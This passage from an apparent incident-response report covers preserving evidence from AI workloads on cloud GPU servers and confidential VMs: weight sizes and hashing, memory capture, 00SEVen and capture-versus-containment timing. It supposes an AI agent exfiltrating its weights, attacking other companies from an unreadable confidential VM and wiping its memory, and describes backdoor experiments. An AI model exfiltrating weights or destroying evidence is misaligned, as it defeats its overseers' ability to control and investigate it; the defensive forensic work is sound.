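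A restart image made for fast recovery is not a substitute for a forensic capture. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues create their images before the software accepts any requests, so the images contain no prompts. NVIDIA also relies on the workload becoming idle before the capture, which may not happen if the program is hostile.

Oygenblik and colleagues instead used NVIDIA's debugger to write GPU memory to a file, which the customer has to enable before the program starts. The raw file doesn't mark where one block of weights ends and the next begins, so their tool finds the boundaries from records in a capture of main memory. The tool recovered all 30 test models, but the largest had about 94 million parameters, and a 405-billion-parameter model is more than 4,000 times that size.

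Accelerator memory is most easily lost when the program exits, because the driver then frees it. Large services restart failed programs automatically, and in one group of about 900 GPUs, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted an average of 46 restarts a day. If a model runs on several servers, isolating one can trigger a restart, since the failure of one process can stall all the others. Pausing a program can also trigger a restart. For example, Ollama, a popular program for running models, restarts GPU tasks that stop responding. If the GPU contents matter, the responder should turn off automatic restarts before isolating the server or pausing the model.

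### How large the weights are

The size of a set of weights is:

number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1, a public model from Meta, has a version with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, its weights take up:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The p5.48xlarge's eight GPUs have a nominal 640 GB of memory (AWS lists about 687 GB), which is too little for the weights. The model needs at least two of these servers, which must also hold the KV cache. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights shrink to 405 GB and fit on one server.

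| Parameters | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Training checkpoint at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1.12 TB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 6.48 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB | 16 TB |

The last column is based on *GoCkpt* (2025), which gives a checkpoint size of 16 GB for a one-billion-parameter model. A training checkpoint is larger than the weights alone because it also contains the optimiser state, which the training program uses to calculate its next changes to the weights. The amount varies with the training method. The Llama training job that Stoyanov and colleagues captured used 54 GB of GPU memory, less than half of what the table gives for a model of that size. An investigator who only wants to test the model needs the weights but not the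 optimiser state.

Sharding is the division of a model into parts across GPUs or files. If two p5.48xlarge servers share the 405-billion-parameter model equally, each holds 405 GB in accelerator memory, or about 51 GB per GPU. Each server may hold half of the model's layers or half of every layer. In both cases, a responder who captures the accelerator memory of only one server gets a fragment that can't run by itself. Each server's disks could still hold a full set of weight files, even though its GPUs hold only half of the model.

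Training checkpoints are usually sharded too. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes checkpoints that many processes save as separate files. A responder needs every file from every server and the index that shows how the files fit together. Letting a save in progress finish is worthwhile, because the newest checkpoint may otherwise be incomplete.

A large service often runs several identical copies of a model. The responder needs to save only one full set of weights if a check confirms that the others match, but each copy has its own logs and in-progress requests to preserve.

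### When a hash is enough

If the instance runs an unmodified public model, the responder does not need to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights that anyone can download again. The responder can instead record the hash of each weight file and compare it with the publisher's. Hugging Face, the main site for public models, lists a hash for each large file.

A matching hash identifies the file exactly. A mismatch is harder to interpret because converting a model to another file format or a lower precision also changes the hash. The responder should keep files that don't match until an investigator has compared their weights with the public version.

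The hash also describes only the file on the disk. The program may have loaded a different file, or someone may have changed the weights after loading. Statistics from GPU memory aren't enough to rule this out. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports a test that compared the average, spread and share of zeros in each layer with those of known models. The test reliably identified the model family, but the original Llama 2 and two versions fine-tuned with further training all had similarity scores of 0.99. To show that nobody has altered the loaded weights, an investigator has to recover them and compare the values.

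| What is on the instance | What to save |
|---|---|
| Unmodified public model | Hashes, model name and version, settings |
| Public model with further training | The changed files, and hashes for the rest |
| Private model with a secure master copy elsewhere | Hashes, after checking that the master copy is intact |
| Model that someone may have stolen | Hashes to compare with the owner's, and the files if the owner or investigators need them |
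| Model still in training | The latest full checkpoint, and the loaded weights if possible |
| Model of unknown origin | All weight files and settings |

Further training sometimes produces an adapter, a small file of changes that the software applies to a public model. An adapter can be under 1 GB even when the model is hundreds of gigabytes, and it may be the only part not available elsewhere. Keeping a copy of a stolen or unknown model is dangerous because anyone who obtains the copy can run it.

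If the responder has taken a snapshot of a network disk, an investigator can hash its files later instead of during the emergency. For weights in object storage, the customer should block deletion and record which version of each file the instance used. If the customer is hostile, the provider can block deletion itself.

The simplest way to save the newest weights of a model in training is to have the training program write a checkpoint, which copies the GPU data to main memory and then to disk. This works only if the responder controls and trusts the program and the quarantine hasn't cut the program off from its checkpoint storage.

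Oygenblik and colleagues captured two image-recognition models every five minutes while the models continued to learn. Partway through, they added training data that planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the image sets off. In one capture the pattern had almost no effect, but in the next, five minutes later, it worked about 98% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. An investigator who had only the earlier capture would have found nothing wrong.

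### What weights, working state and transcripts can prove

With the weights, an investigator can test the model after the incident and look for causes inside it. In another experiment, Oygenblik and colleagues compared two backdoor tests, one that could only query the model and one that used the recovered weights. The query-only test missed the backdoor in every affected model, while the test using the weights found it every time. The models tested were image models far smaller than current language models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, caution that such methods are often approximate in large models and that their results should be treated as indications, not proof.

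Model weights contain no record of a particular incident, so an investigator needs the transcripts and tool-call logs to find out which files an agent opened or which computers it attacked. These show what the model received, wrote and did, and outside records such as flow logs can confirm parts of them. The transcripts and tool-call logs may not show why the model acted as it did, and someone who controlled the guest could have edited them.

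Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that deployed it has the logs and can use them to rule out some explanations. The model's developer has the weights and training data, and can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm occurred but can't distinguish between the possible causes.

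The KV cache is usually the least valuable of the three. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues note that serving software can rebuild it within seconds by processing the request again. The cache therefore adds little if the weights and the full transcript survive. It matters more when the transcript is missing or someone may have falsified it, though an investigator would have to work out the text from the stored numbers.

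To reproduce the model's behavior, an investigator also needs the system prompt, any documents the software retrieved, the results of tool calls, the software version and the settings that control randomness. Even then, the model may respond differently. For a hosted model, the responder should record the exact model version, because the provider may update or withdraw it before anyone can test it.

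Logs may not contain the text of conversations, because serving software can be set to record only times and errors. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), which examines three programs for running models locally, notes that users' prompts may exist only in memory. The responder should therefore open a recent log and check whether it contains this text.

### What to save when there are only minutes

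Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt RFC 3227's order of volatility to AI systems, with accelerator memory at the top, but call its recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools. That assessment is too pessimistic for a model on one GPU with a tested capture procedure, but fair for an eight-GPU server that nobody has prepared for capture. A responder with little time shouldn't spend it on a slow capture that may fail, especially if the same weights are on disk.

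A better order for the model's evidence is:

1. Leave the model's program running and turn off automatic restarts. Request snapshots of the network disks, which will preserve any logs and weights stored there.
2. Copy transcripts and tool-call logs from the local disks, and make sure that outside logging services won't delete theirs.
3. Record the command that started the software, its settings, the system prompt and the paths of the weight files.
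4. Copy any weights on the local disks that exist nowhere else, starting with adapters and the newest complete checkpoint.
5. If the transcript is incomplete, capture the agent's own memory, or all of main memory if there is time.
6. Copy accelerator memory last, unless it holds the only copy of the weights. In that case, move it up to follow the third step.

Suppose a responder has 15 minutes on a p5.48xlarge and can copy 20 gigabits per second to new network disks. The local disks hold 5 GB of transcripts and the full 810 GB of weights for a modified model. Copying the transcripts takes 2 seconds, and copying the weights takes about 5 minutes 24 seconds. Copying all of main memory would take another 14 minutes 40 seconds, which is too long, but a checkpoint of the agent's container could fit in the remaining time.

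## What encrypted memory puts out of reach

A confidential VM is a guest whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the provider's software can't read. The owner can still capture the memory from inside the guest, but a copy made from the host is almost useless. If the owner is hostile or absent, the provider can isolate, freeze or terminate the guest, but can't inspect it to find out what it was doing.

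Amazon keeps its staff out of ordinary guests' memory, but customers have to trust the software on Amazon's hosts to enforce this. In a confidential VM, the processor enforces it, so the protection should hold even if someone replaces the hypervisor.

### Where the key is

The two main technologies are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's version works:

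1. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random key for each guest.
2. It loads the key into the memory controller, which moves data between the chip and main memory. The hypervisor has no access to the connection it uses.
3. The memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on the way back. Inside the chip the data is unencrypted, so the guest can run ordinary software.
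4. Whenever the hypervisor takes over from the guest, the processor encrypts the guest's registers too.

The hypervisor still controls when the guest runs, supplies its memory and carries its network and disk traffic, so it can pause or terminate the guest at any time. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP isn't designed to prevent this.

In TDX, Intel-signed software called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the guest. It runs in a special processor mode, and only software in that mode can use the encryption keys reserved for confidential guests, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The customer has to trust Intel and its module, but not the hypervisor or the cloud operator.

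### What a dump from the host contains

A hypervisor that copies a SEV-SNP guest's memory normally gets ciphertext, but on newer processors it may get only constant default values. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes a feature called ciphertext hiding, which returns these values when the host reads a guest's private memory, so a memory dump could contain little else.

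The host can still read some of the guest's memory. The guest marks certain pages as shared so that it can exchange data with the host, and the processor doesn't encrypt those pages with the guest's key. They include buffers for network packets and disk blocks. If the guest encrypts its connections and disks, these buffers mostly hold encrypted data, but a program that sent something unencrypted may have left traces there. The provider should save the shared pages, along with its copies of the firmware and any kernel it loaded when the guest started.

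Once the hypervisor retires a guest, nobody can decrypt the dump of its memory. The Secure Processor keeps each guest's key in an encrypted record called the guest context, which the hypervisor destroys at that point. The customer can't help, because the key was random and they never had a copy.

Researchers have published attacks that weaken these protections, but the attacks depend on particular hardware, firmware or physical access, so investigators can't rely on them.

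### The debugging setting

AMD and Intel both provide a setting that lets the host read a confidential guest's memory, but someone has to turn it on before the guest starts.

On AMD, the setting is one bit in the guest policy, a set of rules that the guest's owner supplies at launch. If the bit is on, the hypervisor can tell the Secure Processor to decrypt a 4 KiB piece of the guest's memory and write out the plain contents. If the bit is off, the command fails. AMD designed the command for developers, and it would be a laborious way to capture a whole machine. For a guest with 128 GiB, the hypervisor would have to issue it this many times:

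128 GiB ÷ 4 KiB = 33,554,432

The Secure Processor's firmware ties the policy to the guest at launch, and nobody can change it while the guest exists. If a provider could turn debugging on later, the encryption wouldn't protect customers from the provider.

A provider could try to start a guest with debugging secretly turned on, but attestation would expose it. Attestation is a hardware-signed report of the software and settings a confidential VM started with. On AMD, the report contains the guest policy and a measurement, which is a hash of the guest's initial memory. The signing key normally comes from secrets built into the chip. A careful customer checks that debugging is off before sending the guest any sensitive data. The customer can also supply a signed statement of the expected measurement and policy, and the Secure Processor will then refuse to launch a guest that doesn't match.

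TDX works similarly. Intel requires the customer to authorise any debugging when the guest is created, and the guest's attestation report shows whether they did. With debugging on, the host can read the guest's private memory and processor state, according to the QEMU project.

Debugging is unlikely to help in a real incident, because production systems are supposed to have it off. The provider can still obtain an attestation report without the guest's help, using a command that AMD added to its specification in October 2024. The report is worth keeping because the provider can't easily forge it, and an investigator can compare its measurement with known startup images. The report doesn't cover files the guest loaded from disk later, code it downloaded, or anything that happened while it was running.

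### Amazon's enclaves and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves let a customer set aside some of an instance's processors and memory for a smaller, isolated virtual machine. The enclave has no disk, no network connection of its own and no remote login, and it can communicate only with the original instance, called the parent, over a local channel. An administrator of the parent can't read the enclave's memory, so running AVML or LiME on the parent won't capture it. Stopping the parent also ends the enclave and erases its memory.

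Enclaves have a debug mode too, which the customer must choose at startup. It lets the parent read the enclave's console output but not its memory, and it replaces the usual measurements in the attestation report with zeros. A customer who wants evidence from a production enclave therefore has to build logging into the enclave's software in advance.

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends a confidential VM's protection to the GPU. The driver encrypts data moving between the guest and the GPU, and the GPU blocks the host from reading its memory. The H100 protects that memory with access controls rather than encryption. A developer mode relaxes the protections, but switching modes requires a GPU reset, which erases the weights a responder would want to save.

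The owner can still try to copy GPU memory through the driver inside the guest. A procedure that works on an ordinary GPU server may fail in confidential mode, so it needs to be tested in that mode. On some newer systems, the guest can also verify a device and then let it write directly into private memory, as Asad and colleagues describe. Less data then passes through the shared buffers, so the provider can read even less.

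### Disk keys that depend on attestation

Memory encryption doesn't protect a disk, so the owner of a confidential VM usually encrypts the disk from inside the guest. The guest then needs a safe way to get the disk key each time it starts. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) presents a design that uses attestation for this. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The guest starts from a small unencrypted boot image and creates a temporary pair of encryption keys.
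2. The Secure Processor signs a report that contains the guest's measurement and a hash of the temporary public key.
3. The customer's key server checks the signature, the measurement and the debugging setting.
4. If they are acceptable, the server encrypts the disk key so that only this guest can read it, and the guest unlocks its disk.

A snapshot of a disk encrypted inside the guest is unreadable without the key. If the owner cooperates and the key server can export the key, an investigator can open a copy of the disk on a forensic machine.

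If the key server gives keys only to attested guests, the investigator has to start a guest with the same measured software. Adding a forensic tool to the boot image changes the measurement, so the server will reject the guest. Starting the original image may also restart whatever the intruder left on the disk, so the network rules should let the guest reach only the key server. Customers can avoid this problem by storing a recovery key offline or approving a forensic boot image before an incident.

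AMD lets a guest derive disk keys from secrets in the processor it runs on, and data encrypted with such a key can be decrypted only on that processor. The provider then has to keep the original server as well as the snapshot.

The responder should preserve the key server's logs, which may show when the guest restarted and whether its boot software had changed. The responder should also suspend any automatic deletion of old keys. Revoking the guest's access to its disk key is sensible containment, but deleting the only copy of that key would make the disk evidence permanently unreadable.

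### Capturing memory with the owner's help

An owner with administrator rights can run an ordinary capture tool inside a confidential VM, because the processor decrypts each page when the guest reads it. A compromised kernel can still mislead the tool. The owner should test the tool on the same kind of confidential VM, because it will capture the wrong data if it reads a private page as shared or a shared page as private.

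Saving the capture can undo the protection, because on its way to a network disk the memory file normally passes through shared buffers that the hypervisor can read. To keep the contents from the provider, the owner has to encrypt the file inside the guest first. It is safest to use a public key whose private half is on a clean machine, so that an intruder in the guest can't decrypt the finished file either.

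### 00SEVen

The problem is harder when the owner wants to cooperate but can't trust the guest's kernel. With an ordinary VM, the provider could bypass the kernel by reading memory through the hypervisor. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) replaces that method on SEV-SNP with a small forensic agent inside the guest. The agent can read decrypted memory, and the processor protects it from the guest's own operating system.

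The protection comes from AMD's VM privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. These are separate from the usual division between the kernel and ordinary programs. A guest's operating system runs at level 0 by default, but 00SEVen moves it to level 1 and puts the forensic agent at level 0. The agent can read all of the guest's memory and saved registers. The kernel can't read or alter the agent, so an intruder or AI system with full administrator rights can't remove it.

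The owner reads memory remotely:

1. The owner's analysis program opens an encrypted connection to the forensic agent. The hypervisor relays the traffic but can't read it.
2. The agent sends an attestation report that includes its privilege level and a hash of the connection's key. This shows the owner that the connection leads to the real agent and not to an imitation in the operating system.
3. The owner requests individual pages of memory, and the agent returns them.
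4. Software on the owner's machine turns the pages into lists of processes, open files and connections.

The system works with LibVMI, a widely used library for inspecting virtual machines, so investigators can reuse many existing tools.

#### Secure pausing

To get a consistent view of memory, the forensic agent has to stop the operating system but keep running itself. It also can't trust the hypervisor to keep the operating system stopped. Schwarz and Rossow solved this with a bit in each virtual processor's saved registers. The processor won't run that saved state unless the bit is on.

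The agent first requests that the hypervisor pause the operating system on every virtual processor. The agent then turns off the bit in each of the operating system's saved states. If the hypervisor tries to resume the operating system early, the processor blocks the attempt. If the hypervisor never paused one of the virtual processors, the agent can't change the bit and keeps trying, so the owner notices that the analysis has stalled. When the owner has finished, the agent turns the bits back on and the operating system continues.

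The agent can also watch a particular page for changes by removing the operating system's permission to write to it. Any attempted write then pauses the virtual processor and alerts the owner. Schwarz and Rossow used this to catch rootkits as they tried to alter the kernel.

#### Measured costs

Schwarz and Rossow tested 00SEVen on one AMD server, with the owner's analysis program on another machine in the same local network. They compared 00SEVen with an ordinary tool that inspected an unencrypted guest from the same host.

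| Task | Ordinary tool, unencrypted guest | 00SEVen, from another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ten security checks, range of median times | 68–151 ms | 69–204 ms |
| Pause at one watched write, then resume | 0.013 ms | About 1–3 ms, or 45 ms if the guest gives up the processor |

Across the ten checks, 00SEVen took 20% longer on average. In a separate test, it identified the program behind a suspicious connection in about 122 ms. It also detected all four public rootkits that Schwarz and Rossow adapted for the test machine, with median times between 131 and 282 ms.

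The forensic agent adds no overhead when not in use. The software at level 0 reserves 256 MiB of memory by default but needs only around 10 MiB. It has about 13,300 lines of code, far fewer than a full operating system, so it is less likely to contain a flaw that an intruder could exploit.

These results are for targeted questions, not full memory captures. Reading a single 4 KiB page took an average of 0.16 ms over an encrypted connection within the same machine. At that rate, reading all of a 128 GiB guest one page at a time would take:

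33,554,432 pages × 0.16 ms = 5,369 seconds, or about 1 hour 29 minutes

Copying a guest with 2,048 GiB of memory would take almost 24 hours, and the operating system would have to stay paused throughout to keep the copy consistent. Sending many pages per request should be much faster, but Schwarz and Rossow designed the system to avoid large transfers. Network delay matters less for targeted checks. The most demanding one needed 472 requests, so a 20 ms round trip for each would add about nine seconds.

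#### Limits

The customer has to include the forensic agent when the guest starts, so a responder can't add it during an incident. The agent also needs changes to the hypervisor, which a customer of a large cloud provider can't make. The prototype supports only Linux guests.

A dishonest provider could also help the intruder. The hypervisor has to switch to the forensic agent before the agent can lock the operating system, and a malicious hypervisor could use that time to signal malware to erase its traces. Schwarz and Rossow excluded such collusion from their threat model, though they argue that long delays would be noticeable. This is a small concern when the provider is helping with the investigation, but a serious one if the intruder also controls the host.

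### Later systems

Arm's confidential VMs, called realms, have no equivalent of AMD's privilege levels. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the inspection code in the Realm Management Monitor, the trusted software that manages realms from outside, so nothing has to run inside the guest.

RealmEye can read memory and registers, pause the guest and watch particular pages. It also partly guards against collusion, because the monitor can choose when to scan and the hypervisor can't distinguish a scan from a normal switch into the guest. In tests, RealmEye detected a rootkit that hid processes and altered the kernel's system call table. Those tests used a software simulation of an Arm machine, so they didn't measure its speed on real servers. A provider would have to install the modified monitor to use it.

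Schwarz and Rossow outlined a version of 00SEVen for TDX but didn't build it. It would use TD partitioning, which divides one confidential VM into several nested ones, to run a forensic agent in a more protected part than the operating system. Intel updated its specification for TD partitioning in May 2026, which gives developers a basis for this work. For now, a TDX customer should plan to capture memory with ordinary tools inside the guest.

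Other research tries to prevent tampering inside confidential VMs. *PS-UIE* (2026), for example, uses privilege separation to protect program integrity. This could make an intrusion harder, but the responder would still need another way to collect memory.

### When the customer is hostile or absent

A forensic agent that answers only to the owner doesn't help a provider whose customer has disappeared or is running the attack. The provider's options are then much narrower:

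| Evidence | Owner cooperates | Owner is hostile or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Private main memory | Owner captures it from inside the guest | Provider can freeze it but can't read it |
| Memory of a confidential GPU | Owner copies it through the driver, if that works | Provider can't read it |
| Disk encrypted by the guest | Owner supplies the key | Provider can keep a snapshot but can't read it |
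| Startup software and settings | Attestation report and the owner's records | Attestation report and the provider's launch files |
| Network traffic | Both parties' records | Provider's records |

A provider that terminates the guest loses any chance of reading its memory. If it freezes the guest instead, it may still be able to read the memory later if someone who can log in agrees to help or a court orders them to.

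#### How long a freeze can last

The simplest way to freeze a guest is for the hypervisor to stop running its virtual processors. The ciphertext remains in main memory and the key in the hardware. AMD's specification sets no time limit, so in principle the evidence lasts as long as the server has power and the provider doesn't retire the guest. TDX also lets the hypervisor decide when a guest runs, so freezing should work there too.

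In practice, the limit is how long the provider can leave one server undisturbed:

| Event | Can anyone still recover the guest's memory? |
|---|---|
| Hypervisor stops running the guest | Yes, by resuming it on the same server |
| Server loses power or restarts | No |
| Hypervisor retires the guest | No |
| Hypervisor moves encrypted pages to storage | Only while the guest context survives on the server |
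| Provider moves the guest to another server | Only if the customer allowed for this at launch |

The hypervisor can move a guest's pages out of main memory (fourth row), and the Secure Processor encrypts them with a second key, the offline encryption key. The resulting files become useless if the server restarts, because the offline key is in the guest context, but a responder could mistake them for a permanent copy. Customers can also forbid the hypervisor from moving pages out when they launch the guest.

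Moving a SEV-SNP guest to another server requires a migration agent, a separate confidential VM that the customer or provider links to the guest at launch. AMD doesn't allow anyone to export a guest that started without one. Some virtualisation software doesn't support moving encrypted guests. Proxmox's *config*, a patch proposed in 2024, blocks live migration of any guest that uses AMD's memory encryption.

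The provider should therefore take the server out of its maintenance schedule, turn off automatic recovery and protect its power supply. Firmware updates are another risk. AMD can update the Secure Processor's firmware while guests exist, but if the installed version is too old, the provider has to shut the system down first, which means terminating the frozen guest. Schwarz and Rossow paused guests only for the length of an analysis, so a provider should test a freeze of several days before relying on one.

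#### Resuming a frozen guest

As with a suspended instance, reading the memory means resuming the guest, which also resumes the suspect programs. They may detect the pause, because some newer AMD processors give guests a clock that the hypervisor can't adjust, and because old network connections will have failed. Malware could then delete files or keys before the capture tool finishes.

The owner should have the tool and login ready before the provider resumes the guest, and should pause the suspect processes as soon as it resumes. If the login depends on an outside identity service, the network quarantine has to allow access to both that service and the owner's workstation.

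A forensic agent like 00SEVen's would make reading memory much safer. The hypervisor controls which privilege level runs next, so the provider could in principle resume only the agent at level 0 and keep the operating system paused. The owner could then read memory without letting the suspect programs run.

### Whether to require forensic access

Providers could make forensic access a condition of renting a confidential VM by refusing to start any guest that doesn't have an approved forensic agent at level 0. Customers could use attestation to verify which agent it was. It would be harder to decide who should be able to use the agent.

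Suppose an AI system in a confidential VM is attacking other companies, and the customer doesn't respond. The provider can stop the attack from that machine, but without access to memory it may not learn which model was running, whether someone had stolen the weights, or which other machines the system held passwords for. If copies are running elsewhere, the evidence that would help find them is in memory nobody can read. Anyone planning such an attack also has a reason to choose confidential VMs.

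Customers, however, pay for confidential VMs so that they don't have to trust the provider. Schwarz and Rossow name finance and health companies as typical users. Asad and colleagues contrast the protection with a provider's usual safeguards, such as background checks and access audits, which depend on people following rules. If the provider can open every guest, its customers depend on those rules again. Anyone who stole the provider's access could read every customer's data, and a government could order the provider to use that access. A determined attacker could avoid the requirement by renting from another provider or buying hardware.

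| Who controls access | Useful against a hostile customer? | Effect on confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | No | Little, if the forensic agent has no flaws |
| The provider | Yes | Removes the main protection customers pay for |
| An outside body and the provider together | Yes, if both act in time | Customers have to trust that they won't misuse it |

Turning on the debugging setting for every guest would be the worst way to provide access. It would let the provider's software read memory without the customer's approval, and well-configured key servers would refuse to release disk keys to those guests.

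A recoverable key is also technically possible, because AMD's migration agent can receive a guest's context, including the offline encryption key. Whoever controls the migration agent could preserve a readable copy of memory after the original server is gone. That would remove the time limit on a freeze, but a stolen copy could expose the customer's data indefinitely. The customer would know about the arrangement because the attestation report identifies the migration agent.

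Requiring provider-controlled access for all customers would be a bad policy because it would expose many innocent customers and miss attackers who go elsewhere. Shared control is easier to justify for a small group of high-risk workloads, such as very large AI models. 00SEVen's forensic agent already accepts connections only from a certificate chosen in advance, and a developer could change it to require approval from two parties. Schwarz and Rossow didn't test this, and it would need clear rules about who may approve access and how quickly.

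Providers can prepare for an incident without access to memory. They can keep network records outside the guest, and for high-risk AI workloads they can require customers to send logs of the system's tool calls to an independent store. Their terms of service can also allow them to freeze a guest without warning and state how long they will hold it. A frozen guest occupies expensive hardware, so without such a policy, staff may terminate it before anyone has time to find the owner.

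## Choosing the order: containment speed against evidence

Responders should usually isolate an instance before capturing its memory, while leaving a path open for the capture tool. On the example p5.48xlarge, isolating first delays the memory capture by about two minutes, whereas capturing first can let an attack run for another 15 minutes to more than an hour. Capturing first makes sense when the machine is doing little harm and its programs might erase evidence once they lose the network. Responders should terminate the instance immediately only when the harm is serious and neither isolation nor a freeze can stop it.

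### Three orders from Amazon

Amazon has published three designs for automating this work, and each puts the steps in a different order.

The workflow by Kauffman and Jakubowski copies memory and disks before isolating the machine, so the machine stays online until both copies finish. If a capture fails, the workflow isolates the machine anyway. The workflow also starts by giving the machine a role that can read from S3 storage. Anyone who controls the machine can use that access until the workflow replaces the role with one that denies everything.

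AWS's *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2* (2022) captures memory and disk in parallel. According to AWS's *Architecture overview*, it isolates the instance after capturing memory, and only if the responder used Security Hub, Amazon's service for collecting security alerts, to choose an action that includes isolation. AWS's *Guidance for Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2 and EKS* tells customers not to run the sample code in production accounts, so they need to adapt and test it first.

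Ben Eichorst of AWS outlines a design that copies the disks, isolates the machine and then captures memory. His detailed steps, however, collect data from the operating system before moving the machine into quarantine. This order matters because his quarantine group has no rules, so if the workflow applied it first, the machine probably couldn't reach Systems Manager, the service that runs the capture.

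| Order | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Copy memory and disks, then isolate | Memory shows the machine as it was before anyone disconnected it | The attack continues until both copies finish |
| Copy both in parallel, isolate after memory | A slow disk copy doesn't delay isolation | The attack continues during the memory capture, and a wrong setting can leave the machine connected |
| Copy disks, isolate, then capture memory | The attack ends soonest | Programs may react to losing the network, and the quarantine may block the capture tool |

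Official advice is split too. AWS's *Incident Response Playbook* calls it "essential" to capture memory before isolating or shutting down a system. Its steps place isolation after examination of the copied disks, which could leave the machine connected for hours. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells responders to isolate affected systems immediately and to snapshot cloud disks. It allows powering a machine down only if they can't disconnect it, because a shutdown destroys evidence in memory.

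One of the two documents covers ransomware, which encrypts more files with every minute of delay. The other, Amazon's playbook, covers forensics in general, including machines that may be doing no immediate damage.

### The race between capture and destruction

Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026), in *CUSTOS*, describe the problem as a race. Let *t*C be the time from the start of the response until the capture finishes, and *t*R the time until something destroys the evidence. The evidence survives only if:

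*t*C < *t*R

To test this, they planted a secret in a Docker container's memory, then requested a CRIU checkpoint and sent a kill signal at the same moment. The secret was lost in all 1,000 trials. When the kill had to wait for the checkpoint to finish, the secret survived in all 1,000.

The capture did not finish in time because killing a container took about 9 milliseconds, while checkpointing one with 260 MiB of memory took about 160. Slower containment methods left enough time. Kubernetes, for example, took about two seconds to force a container's removal. A grace period helps only if the program keeps running during it, and a program that exited when asked stopped in about 10 milliseconds.

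#### Comparison with periodic checkpoints

An alternative is to checkpoint a suspicious program every second or two, so that a recent copy already exists when someone kills it. Srinivasan and Paramadilok compared this with delaying the kill, in 200 trials of each method. They looked for data that had been in memory since the program started, and for a connection to the attacker's server that opened only during the attack.

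| | Kill waits for capture | Checkpoint every 2 seconds | Checkpoint every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived data recovered | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Attacker's connection recovered | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Delay added to the kill | 0.14 seconds | None | None |
| Time the program spent suspended | 0.12 seconds, once | 4.9% of the time | 9.8% of the time |
| Storage | 10 MB per incident | 9.4 MB, plus 59 KB per second | 9.4 MB, plus 120 KB per second |

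The program was already running when the attack began, but the connection didn't exist yet. The latest periodic checkpoint had finished about half a second before the kill, too early to include the connection. With neither periodic checkpoints nor a delayed kill, the capture recovered nothing in any of the 200 trials.

Periodic checkpoints could still be useful for an AI agent, because they would preserve earlier parts of its transcript even if it later wiped its memory. They would probably miss whatever it did just before containment.

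#### Freezing until the copy is safe

A finished checkpoint may still be on the machine that the responder is about to destroy. This is acceptable when killing one container, because the file survives on the host. Before terminating a whole instance, the responder has to wait until the checkpoint is safely stored elsewhere.

Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested three points at which to allow the kill, with 1,000 trials of each. The secret survived every time, but the program's activity during the wait varied greatly:

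| When the kill went ahead | Delay | Reduction in the program's activity |
|---|---|---|
| After the checkpoint finished | 0.18 seconds | 93.0% |
| After the copy was safely stored, with the program running meanwhile | 1.31 seconds | 12.2% |
| After the copy was safely stored, with the program frozen meanwhile | 1.34 seconds | 98.1% |

The experiment measured the program's activity by counting writes to a local file and compared the count with that of an unrestrained program over the same length of time. The results show why a responder who has to wait for storage should keep the program frozen, but they don't show how much data an attacker could steal.

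#### Limits of the experiments

The largest container had 8 GiB of memory, and capturing an 8 GiB process took about 1.2 seconds. Copying most of the memory before the freeze reduced the final pause to about a tenth of a second, but only when the program wasn't changing its memory. The p5.48xlarge has 256 times as much memory as that container and needs minutes or longer, so a kill command issued during the capture will take effect before the capture finishes. Delaying the kill until the capture is done would still work, but the delay would be long enough for serious harm unless the responder also isolates or freezes the machine.

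Delaying the responder's kill command doesn't stop a program from destroying its own evidence. In the tests, a program could wipe its memory in about 3 milliseconds or exit in about 7, while capturing the same amount of memory took about 65. Some security software also bypasses the delay by killing programs from inside the Linux kernel. Customers who use such software should check whether it can be set to raise an alert instead.

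Evidence can disappear before the response starts. In another test, Srinivasan and Paramadilok triggered captures with the detection programs Falco, which watches system calls, and Suricata, which watches network traffic. The first checkpoint included the attacker's connection in all 1,000 trials with Falco but in only 763 with Suricata.

### A timetable for the example machine

Suppose an AI agent on the p5.48xlarge begins uploading 690 GB of weights at 10:00, at one gigabit per second (7.5 GB per minute), and an alert reaches the responder immediately. The timetable uses these assumptions:

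- Turning on termination protection and requesting snapshots of the network disks takes one minute.
- Isolating the machine, including ending connections that survive the security-group change, takes two minutes.
- Logging in and starting the capture tool takes two minutes.
- The link to new network disks carries 20 gigabits per second, so copying main memory takes about 15 minutes and copying all the local disks takes 3 hours 25 minutes.
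- Freezing the guest takes one minute.

| Step | Isolate first | Capture first | Freeze first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the guest | Not used | Not used | 10:00–10:01 |
| Protect the instance and request disk snapshots | 10:00–10:01 | 10:00–10:01 | 10:01–10:02 |
| Isolate | 10:01–10:03 | 10:18–10:20 | 10:02–10:04 |
| Log in and start the capture tool | 10:03–10:05 | 10:01–10:03 | Not needed |
| Copy main memory | 10:05–10:20 | 10:03–10:18 | 10:04–10:19 |
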